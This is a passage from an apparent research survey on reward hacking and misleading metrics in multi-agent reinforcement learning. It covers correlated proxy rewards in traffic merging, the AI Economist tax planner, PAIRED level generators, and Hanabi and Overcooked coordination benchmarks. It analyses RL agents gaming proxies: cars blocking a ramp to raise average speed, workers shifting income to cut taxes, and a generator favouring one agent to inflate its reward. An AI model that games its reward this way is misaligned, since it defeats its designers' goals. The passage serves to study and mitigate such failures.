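Average speed seems a sensible proxy because, in ordinary traffic, faster cars usually mean shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. It calls a reward an r-correlated proxy if the reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

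This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues', under which a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. It also depends on the base policy. In the ten-car example, blocking with an average travel time of 80 seconds is hacking if the base policy averages 30 seconds, but not if it averages 90.

In the merge task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed correlated positively with the true reward when the controlled cars imitated human driving. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the same task, the only negative correlation among the cases they tested. Pan and colleagues compared total rewards over whole runs of policies trained on the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. A designer who checks a proxy only on ordinary traffic could therefore approve one that fails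 once a learner optimises it.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so one remedy is to penalise the policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ₀(s, a) the same share for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference between them by

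χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1,

and train the policy to maximise

J(proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where J(proxy) is the average proxy reward, weighted by the same discounting, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty. They prove that if the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy exceeds this penalty, its true reward has also improved. The proof requires that the policy never does anything the base policy never does.

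Suppose a car stands still on the ramp 1 percent of the time under the base policy, and r is 0.6. If a new policy raises that share to 2 percent and changes nothing else, χ² is about 0.01 and the penalty is 0.08σ. If it raises the share to 50 percent, χ² is about 24 and the penalty is 3.9σ. A short wait therefore adds only a small penalty, while a permanent block is worthwhile only if it brings a very large gain in average speed.

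Laidlaw and colleagues trained merge policies with γ = 0.99 and five random starting points per setting. The table gives the median true return, in thousands, at the best penalty weight they tried. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving (base policy) | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty on differences in action probabilities | −1.29 |
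| Trained on average speed, penalty on √χ² | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training with the √χ² penalty achieved 84 percent of the improvement over human driving that training on the true reward did. Penalising differences in action probabilities, which is closer to common practice in training language models, did almost as well in traffic control. It did much worse in the glucose simulator, where small changes in each insulin dose added up to dangerous glucose levels.

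These results depend on choosing the right weight λ, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. The best λ was 0.00004, or 0.2σ, which the formula would give only if the correlation were about 0.98. At a quarter of that weight, the median return fell to −54.35.

At half the best weight, the median was −1.35 but the standard deviation was 30.28, so one or two of the five runs probably ended up blocking the ramp while the others merged. The result supports Pan and colleagues' view that the two behaviours are distinct, but it also shows that which one a policy learns can depend on chance. An apparent threshold in network size could therefore shift from one set of training runs to the next.

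### Preparing for the worst reward, or repairing the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. If m is the policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, its guaranteed gain in true reward is

rm − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

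also in standard deviations. They report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. However, this guarantee becomes positive at m = √((1 − r²)χ²), exactly where the earlier one does. Both methods can therefore certify the same policies as better than the base policy, although they may choose different ones among them.

Another approach changes the reward instead of restricting the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the original proxy and adds a learned correction. The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy. If the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for what happened in the worse run. In the merge task, this would reduce the reward for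 blocking the ramp and leave the reward for fast, flowing traffic mostly intact.

In the traffic experiments, the repaired reward produced policies that beat the reference policy, and longer training did not bring the hacking back. After the first two corrections, the method only matched one that learned a reward from comparisons alone, whereas it was clearly ahead in the other three environments. The averages come from three training runs, and a program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons. A person watching a 300-step recording might notice a car stuck on the ramp but could easily misjudge a smaller difference in average travel time.

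## Tax and level design: rule-setters that learn alongside the agents

Researchers wrote and repaired the traffic rewards by hand, but in two other systems a learner sets the incentives while the agents are still learning to respond to them. One is a simulated economy in which a planner sets taxes, and the other is a training method in which a generator builds the levels that agents play. The designer must choose a reward for the rule-setter as well as for the agents.

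### Workers and a planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott et al., 2020) simulates an economy of four workers on a grid. Workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house, which earns the builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins depending on skill. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, split into ten tax periods. At the start of each period, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, workers pay each bracket's rate on the part of their income that falls within it, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among them.

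A worker that has C coins and has done L units of labour has a utility of

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where η (eta) is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. The worker's reward at each step is the change in u. A later preprint of the study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), set η to 0.23 and the labour cost of building a house to 2.1. A worker with 1,000 coins then gains about 4.1 units of utility from a house that pays 20 coins, so building is worthwhile. At a tax rate of 80 percent, it keeps 4 coins and gets another 4 back as its quarter of the revenue. Together these are worth about 1.6 units, less than the labour, so it does better not to build.

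The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues mainly define as

W = equality × productivity.

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality uses the Gini coefficient G, as in the shared-resource games, but with a different scale: it is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), which falls to 0 if one of the N workers has all the coins. For four workers, ordered from the poorest (C₁) to the richest (C₄), multiplying out the formula gives

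W = 2C₁ + (4/3)C₂ + (2/3)C₃ + 0 × C₄.

The richest worker's coins therefore add nothing to the score until taxes or trade move them to someone else. The score also leaves out labour, so a tax schedule that made everyone work twice as long for slightly more coins would score higher.

Discounting also makes training favour welfare that arrives early. Without it, the planner's rewards add up to the welfare gained by the end of the episode. At γ = 0.998, the value in the 2021 version, a gain at the last step keeps only 14 percent of its weight.

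### Why learning at both levels is unstable

As the planner and the workers learn, each changes the problem the other has to solve. A higher tax rate reduces the reward a worker gets for the same work, so habits that used to be worthwhile may no longer be. When workers change their habits, the same tax schedule produces a different level of welfare.

Training is most fragile in its early stages. Most actions require labour and few bring income, so an unskilled worker facing high, erratic taxes can learn to do nothing. The planner then observes low welfare under almost any tax schedule and learns little about which taxes are good.

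Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes, then introduced taxes and gradually raised the cap on rates from 10 to 100 percent. They also rewarded the planner for choosing randomly at first, so that workers faced many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. In the journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the planner's reward still swung widely early in training. If the planner started optimising too soon, it failed to improve.

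### Comparison with other tax systems

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market without taxes, the 2018 US federal schedule, whose rates rise from 10 to 37 percent, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula gives the best tax rate at income z in a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z)).

Here G(z) is the average weight the planner gives to people with incomes above z (not the Gini coefficient), and α(z) depends on the shape of the income distribution. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra coin.

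| Version and number of workers | Compared with | Result for the learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, four | Free market | Equality 47% higher, productivity 11% lower |
| 2020, four | Saez formula | Equality × productivity 16% higher |
| 2022, four | Saez formula | Equality × productivity over 12% higher |
| 2022, ten | Saez formula | Equality × productivity 8.6% higher |

In the 2020 version, the Saez formula came second, 16 percent behind the planner, so the planner's lead over the US schedule was larger than 16 percent. With ten workers, the US schedule often beat the Saez formula. In the 2022 version, the planner's lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant on one of the six maps.

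The Saez formula was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it maximises a weighted sum of utilities rather than equality times productivity. When Zheng and colleagues trained the planner on a weighted average of utilities instead, its lead over the formula fell to about 8 percent with four workers and 2 percent with ten.

The formula also depends heavily on the elasticity. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated it from the workers' recent incomes. In the later versions, they found that a standard estimate gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3. With G = 0.4 and α = 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the recommended rate from 26 to 9 percent. They used the best value in the later comparisons, which may be one reason the lead shrank from 16 to 12 percent, though other settings changed too.

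They attribute much of the gap between 0.87 and 3 to trade. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled worker paid it directly. But that worker bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. The Saez formula assumes that workers do not affect each other in this way. In a one-step economy where this assumption held, the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula gives.

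### Shifting income between tax periods

Skilled workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose a worker earns 200 coins over two periods, and the boundary between tax brackets is 100 coins. The table shows the worker's total tax under two schedules.

| Income in the two periods | 40% up to 100 coins, 10% above | 10% up to 100 coins, 40% above |
|---|---|---|
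| 100 and 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 200 and 0 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 0 = 50 |

Concentrating the income in one period saves 30 coins when rates fall with income, because the second 100 coins are taxed at 10 percent instead of 40, and costs 30 coins when rates rise. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that workers shifted income under the planner's schedule and the Saez formula, which both had lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the US schedule.

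The simulation taxes only the increase in a worker's coins over the period, so a worker could collect materials in one period and build in the next without hiding any income. The worker's reward was the one the designers intended, but the tax schedule had a weakness because it treated each period separately.

In the two-period example with four workers, one worker's income shifting reduces each worker's share of the revenue by 7.5 coins. The worker that shifts its income still gains 22.5 coins, while the other three lose 7.5 each. If that worker is the richest, W falls by 7.5 × (2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 30. The planner therefore has a reason to prevent income shifting, unless doing so would lower W by more through lost production.

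The planner did not prevent workers from concentrating their income to reduce their taxes. During training, it raised the rates on incomes up to 9 coins and between 39 and 160 coins, and kept the others low. The final schedule still had lower rates between 160 and 510 coins than just below, so workers could still gain by concentrating income. Compared with the other tax systems, at least 64 percent more incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins, and 92 percent fewer fell above 510. This is consistent with workers moving income into a bracket with a lower rate, though it could also reflect ordinary changes in how much they worked.

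Zheng and colleagues stress that the planner achieved the highest welfare despite the income shifting. That is a fair claim about the planner's objective, but it does not show that the shifting was harmless. A tax on each worker's total income over the episode would remove the advantage of shifting income, and comparing welfare under the two taxes would show how much the shifting reduced it.

### From simulated workers to people

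In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people, who played a modified version of the game online for money. They used one fixed schedule based on the planner's, switched off trading because no interface was usable enough, and divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the trained agents. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, so the 16 percent lead did not carry over to people. In a second set of games, it beat all the alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players' utility.

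Unlike the trained agents, people often blocked each other's access to materials or trapped each other in corners. This behaviour could change which taxes work best.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people can respond only with the actions included in the simulation. Real taxpayers can hide income or move abroad, which the simulated workers cannot do. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions do not apply to real economies. They also could not explain the learned tax schedules intuitively, so a government would find it hard to judge whether one depended on a quirk of the simulation.

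### Building levels with regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave a learner control over the environment instead of the taxes. Its method, PAIRED, trains an agent called the protagonist on levels built by a generator. In the main experiments the levels were mazes, and the generator chose where to put the walls, the goal and the starting point.

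A generator rewarded for lowering the protagonist's score can simply wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, which plays the same levels. If U(A, θ) and U(P, θ) are the antagonist's and protagonist's returns on level θ, the generator and the antagonist both receive

U(A, θ) − U(P, θ),

and the protagonist receives the negative of this. Suppose that solving a maze faster earns a higher score.

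| Level | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Generator's reward for low protagonist scores | Generator's reward in PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In PAIRED, the generator gets no reward for an impossible level. Its best choice is the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the generator has to find a harder one.

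The difference in scores estimates regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's own. The best possible score isn't known for every new maze, so the antagonist's score is used instead. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, the true regret is high but the estimate is zero.

Dennis and colleagues reduced the noise by letting each agent play a level several times and subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. The estimate can be positive even if the agents are equally good. If each agent plays a maze four times and has a 50% chance of solving it for a score of 1 each time, the expected difference is about 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. The estimate then reflects how unreliable the protagonist is on a solvable maze, which is still useful for training.

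On two difficult test mazes designed by people, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40 and 18 percent of attempts. Agents whose generator was rewarded when they scored low succeeded in 10 and 0 percent, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded. The generator had no influence on these tests, so the results are good evidence that the protagonists had learned to navigate mazes.

Other tasks exposed weaknesses in the reward. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), PAIRED failed to learn, partly because the two agents' scores were so similar early in training that the generator received almost no signal. The solution was to drop the fixed roles and treat whichever agent scored higher as the antagonist. *Watts* (2022), which presents software for this kind of training, considers a generator that can also choose to place nothing. It describes the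 equilibrium as a blank level with no goal or agent, where everyone scores zero. Once the protagonist can match the antagonist on every level, a blank level is as good for the generator as any other. Until then, a level where the antagonist outscores the protagonist gives the generator a higher reward.

### A generator that took sides

Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED failed in a robotics trial by Dennis and colleagues. The generator, which could change the resistance of a robot's joint during an episode, applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the difference in their scores and therefore the generator's reward.

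The researchers did not establish how the generator distinguished between the two agents. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state showed which of them was in control. The antagonist may also have learned to return to states that the generator could recognise.

The regret estimate assumes that both agents face the same level. This was true in the mazes, where the generator finished building before either agent started. In the robotics trial, each agent faced its own sequence of forces, so the generator's reward became

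U(A, θ_A) − U(P, θ_P).

Suppose both agents are equally skilled and would score 80 without interference. If the generator helps the antagonist reach 95 and limits the protagonist to 20, the estimated regret is 75, even though both agents would have scored the same under the same forces.

Dennis and colleagues' 2020 paper reports a more successful experiment with a simulated hopping robot. The generator applied extra forces to each joint at every step, but the task remained solvable. The protagonist also coped better with changes in mass and friction than an agent trained against a purely adversarial generator. The two accounts probably describe different experiments. Together they suggest that a generator that acts during the episode can favor one agent over another, but does not always learn to.

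Forbidding the generator and the antagonist to cooperate would be a poor fix, because Dennis and colleagues' proof that the protagonist learns to minimise its worst-case regret assumes the other two respond to it as a team. Choosing the forces before the episode and applying the same sequence to both agents would preserve the comparison, but the forces could no longer adapt to the robot's movements. Dropping the fixed roles would not be enough, since the generator could still create a difference by helping either agent.

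### Who loses from the exploit

In the tax simulation, workers exploited the rule-setter by shifting income, which reduced the revenue available for redistribution. Further training could therefore push the rule-setter towards a better tax schedule, if one existed. In the robotics trial, the rule-setter and one of the agents both benefited, while the protagonist lost out and had no control over the forces, so further training reinforced the favouritism instead of correcting it.

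The planner's welfare score also remains meaningful when workers shift their income, because it counts the coins they hold. PAIRED's estimated regret is unreliable when the generator favours one agent, because a high value could come from either useful levels or the favouritism. Researchers can find out which by testing both agents under identical forces that the generator does not control.

### Learned incentives beyond taxes

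Later studies have applied learned planners to other economic problems, sometimes with a different reward. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) used the AI Economist's method for comparison. In the original economy, it kept the reward for changes in welfare at each step. In its own simulations, where only one of the planner's decisions per episode counted for learning, it rewarded the planner for the whole episode's welfare. This avoids favouring early gains within an episode, but gives the planner only one reward to learn from for each decision.

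*Deep mechanism design* (2025) discusses planners that encourage cooperation over shared resources such as fish stocks. A planner could use incentives or penalties to steer people towards an equilibrium in which everyone limits their catch, drawing on the norms that communities have developed for grazing, fishing and irrigation. If limiting catches is an equilibrium even without those incentives or penalties, the planner could in principle withdraw them once people have reached it, whereas a tax that redistributes income has to stay in force.

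## Hanabi and Overcooked: scores earned with familiar partners

In a fully cooperative game, no agent can gain at another's expense, and the shared reward can match the designer's goal exactly. The benchmark score can still mislead if researchers test agents only with copies of themselves, because agents can come to depend on their training partners, just as SMAC's agents depended on one enemy script. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in Hanabi and Overcooked.

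Self-play is safer in two-player zero-sum games than in cooperative games. An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, and an opponent that plays badly can only improve that result. Cooperative policies have no such guarantee, because a partner's unexpected move hurts both players.

### Hanabi and the price of losing

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the card game Hanabi as a benchmark. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

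- It gives a hint, pointing out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. This uses up one of eight information tokens.
- It discards a card, which recovers a token.
- It plays a card. If the card does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. The team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play.

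Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. In much of the research, the team instead keeps the points it had reached. The scoring rule affects how much risk a good player should take. Suppose a team has 15 points and one life left, and a player is considering playing a card that may not fit. The table gives the chance of success above which playing it raises the expected score.

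| Situation | Lost game scores zero | Lost game keeps its points |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn of the game | 94% | Any chance at all |
| Earlier turn, where caution would lead to 20 points and a successful play to 21 | 95% | 83% |

A failed play on the last turn loses 15 points under the first rule and none under the second. Bard and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter little in self-play, where partners rarely misread each other, but found that it mattered considerably with unfamiliar partners.

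The ranking of Hanabi programs also depends on which statistic researchers report. In two-player games, a hand-written program called SmartBot averaged 22.99 points and got a perfect score 29.6 percent of the time. Another program, FireFlower, averaged slightly less, at 22.56 points, but got a perfect score in 52.6 percent of games. Its creator had designed it to maximise the chance of a perfect score.

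### Private signals

Because hints are scarce, good players give each one extra meaning. If someone points out a single red card, a human player will often infer that the card is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise, and even a stranger can make this inference.

Self-play agents also invent signals that no stranger could work out. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. Suppose that, by chance, a player hints blue slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. A partner that responds by playing that card earns a little more, so training strengthens the response, which in turn can lead the first player to use the signal more consistently. Another training run may give blue a different meaning.

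Bard and colleagues found that Hanabi agents with about equal scores used hints differently. One used a colour hint to show that its partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to show which card to play. In two-player games, their agents averaged 20 points or more when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with other agents, in some cases almost to zero. A lost game counted as zero in these tests, which made the fall steeper.

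These agents earned their 20 points by playing 20 cards correctly, so they had not hacked the reward. A private code is sound play for a team that will never change, but it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of how well an agent cooperates with other partners.

### The lever game

To measure cooperation with others, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected return when policy π₁ takes the first seat and π₂ the second, the cross-play score of two trained teams A and B is

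½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where A₁ is team A's policy for the first seat, and so on. The self-play score of team A is J(A₁, A₂).

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward. Otherwise, they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9.

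Agents trained together settle on one of the nine better levers and receive 1.0 every time. A separately trained pair is equally likely to have settled on any of the nine, so two agents from different pairs match only one time in nine. An agent paired with a stranger does better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
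|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A benchmark that reported only self-play scores would rank the two methods the wrong way round.

Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, finds the 0.9 lever by changing the training objective. It uses the symmetries of the game, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the game itself unchanged. If Φ is the set of symmetries, training maximises

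E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is drawn at random from Φ and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers. A policy that always chooses lever 3 then meets a partner that chooses lever 3 only one time in nine, and earns 0.11. The 0.9 lever has no equal to swap places with, so a policy that chooses it always earns 0.9. It would remain the better choice at any reward above 0.11.

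Hu and colleagues prove that if every designer uses Other-Play, no designer can do better by switching to another method. The proof does not cover partners trained in other ways. In the lever game, for example, an Other-Play agent scores zero when paired with a self-play agent, because the two never choose the same lever.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hanabi's rules treat all five colours alike, so the colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. In every training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling. A code in which blue means "play the first card" then fails, because one agent's blue may be its partner's red.

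Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing algorithm called SAD. They also tried a variant of SAD that was also trained to predict whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 teams with each method, using four network designs, and paired them with each other.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
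| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores lie within 0.16 points of each other, while the cross-play scores range from 2.5 to 22, so the self-play scores alone would show almost nothing about how well these agents play with a new partner.

Other-Play alone left a large gap because shuffling the colours does not rule out every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", which works under all 120 relabellings. The smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly with each other, and more complex ones developed a wider range of strategies.

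Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 percent of games. These averages include the points teams had earned before losing all their lives. If those lost games had scored zero, the Other-Play agent would still have come first, with an average between 4.95 and 13.75. The self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75, because its teams survived only three of 20 games. The Other-Play agent's actual average was close to the roughly 15 points that an earlier hand-written program had achieved with people.

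Later work has tried to avoid specifying the symmetries by hand. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns them. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) instead gives agents a large bonus for acting randomly during training. It proves that, for a simplified form of learning, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, so cross-play and self-play scores become equal. It also reports the best cross-play score so far between separately trained Hanabi agents.

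However, equal scores can both be low. In the lever game, a large bonus would keep both players choosing almost at random. With such a partner, a 1.0 lever earns about 0.10 on average and the 0.9 lever about 0.09, so neither player has a reason to favour the 0.9 lever, which would let them coordinate. Both scores would be close to 0.1.

### Overcooked and its rewards

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other standard benchmark, which is based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives both players a reward of 20, and the score is the total over 400 steps.

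The designers added shaped rewards for three intermediate steps: putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup is cooking, and taking soup from a pot with a dish. As the second reward is described, an agent might collect it repeatedly by putting the dish down and picking it up again. The shaped rewards shrink steadily to zero, as they do in OpenAI's sumo games, and this ends any such incentive. In self-play, they reach zero after 2.5 million training steps in four of the five kitchen layouts and after 3.5 million in the fifth.

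Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games per layout played by pairs of people, and trained networks to imitate the players. They trained a new agent with one of these networks as its partner, then tested it with another network trained on separate recordings.

Agents trained in self-play did far worse with the test partner than with themselves, and struggled to match even the plain imitation of a human player. The test partner's slow play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with that partner did much better. The agent trained with the other imitation came closer to that result than the self-play agents did.

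A study with 60 people gave a weaker result in the same direction. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play agents in three layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead over ordinary self-play (p = 0.01) and over agents trained in a small population (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. This analysis left out games in which people mostly watched or obstructed the agent. With those games included, the lead over ordinary self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

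The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one layout with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would walk round the kitchen in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Human players learned to work around these habits, but the imitations could not. This may be why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the imitations.

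### Poor coordination or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The human model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped by exposing the agent to more varied situations, whether or not the model resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also have added variety but did not solve the problem.

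Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found strong support for the idea that unfamiliar situations can look like poor coordination. They first illustrate this with a button game, in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of them lights up, so Bob can always identify the animal from the bulb, whichever button Alice chose. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

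They then trained ten agents on each Overcooked layout. Some always began from the normal starting position, while others began from situations that had come up when the ten agents played with each other. The latter still trained only with themselves.

| Layout | Normal start: self-play | Normal start: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
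| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had no gap to begin with. Varied starting positions nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, no pairing failed completely any more, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The remaining gaps support a slightly weaker claim. The test was also lenient, because the starting situations came from play with the same agents that later served as strangers.

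Other researchers have criticised the layouts themselves. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) points out that in Asymmetric Advantages each player can make and deliver soup alone, although cooperation saves walking. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that all five original layouts have one recipe, made only from onions, so the only uncertainty about a partner is where it will go. The paper instead uses a kitchen with tomatoes and three recipes, where each cook has to infer which soup the other is making.

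Researchers still don't agree on which layouts are demanding. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) kept only those where it judged that high scores require collaboration, including Asymmetric Advantages. But in Gessler and colleagues' experiment, agents scored no lower on that layout with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones, so a good cross-play score there is weak evidence that an agent can adapt to a new partner.

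### Hidden recipes

OvercookedV2 makes coordination necessary by giving the cooks different information. Each sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and in the new layouts only one can see which recipe to cook. Wrong deliveries can bring a penalty. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of task:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner.
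- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to agree on signals as they play.
- In Demo Cook, the informed cook can show what is needed only by starting to cook it.

Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by inventing other signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. The table gives average scores on the simpler version of each task. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

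| Task | Self-play agents with themselves | Self-play agents, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Other-Play, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

No method came close to the self-play scores, though varied starting positions closed much of the gap in Demo Cook. Unfamiliar situations therefore account for part of the difficulty there too. Fictitious Co-Play had the smallest gaps between self-play and cross-play scores, but in Demo Cook this was because it scored only 22 in self-play. Researchers need to report both scores, since agents that play badly with everyone can also have a small gap.

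### How unfamiliar is the partner?

Most cross-play tests pair agents trained by the same program from different random starting points. This stands in for playing with an agent that someone else built, but it can be too easy. Bard and colleagues found that separate runs of one algorithm, Rainbow, reached nearly identical Hanabi strategies, perhaps because the agents remembered only the last action. These agents would probably have played well with each other, but the Rainbow agent did poorly with agents trained by another algorithm.

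*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested the proxy for Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. The researchers built 22 versions of the training program that differed in details such as the network design and the discount factor, and kept the 11 that learned to play well. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring for Other-Play, but one research team wrote all the versions, and versions written by independent teams might differ more.

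Coordination is harder between agents trained with different methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that most methods lost much of their score with such partners in the Multi-Destination Spread task, though the method it proposes did not. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests agents in Overcooked using cross-play, an imitation of human play and real participants. For Hanabi, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained human-like partners on more than 100,000 human games. Its organisers released 3,079 other games for training but kept the partners on their own server, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to them.

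*DuoCook* (2026), a visual benchmark inspired by Overcooked, has one model control both cooks. It tests planning and the division of work, but its designers say it does not test whether a model can understand an independent partner.

### Language models and the cat-and-dog game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used nine small games to test whether language models avoid arbitrary signals, as they might because they can read the rules and reason about a stranger. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. The pair scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, or lose 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game for a score of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a score of 0.5.

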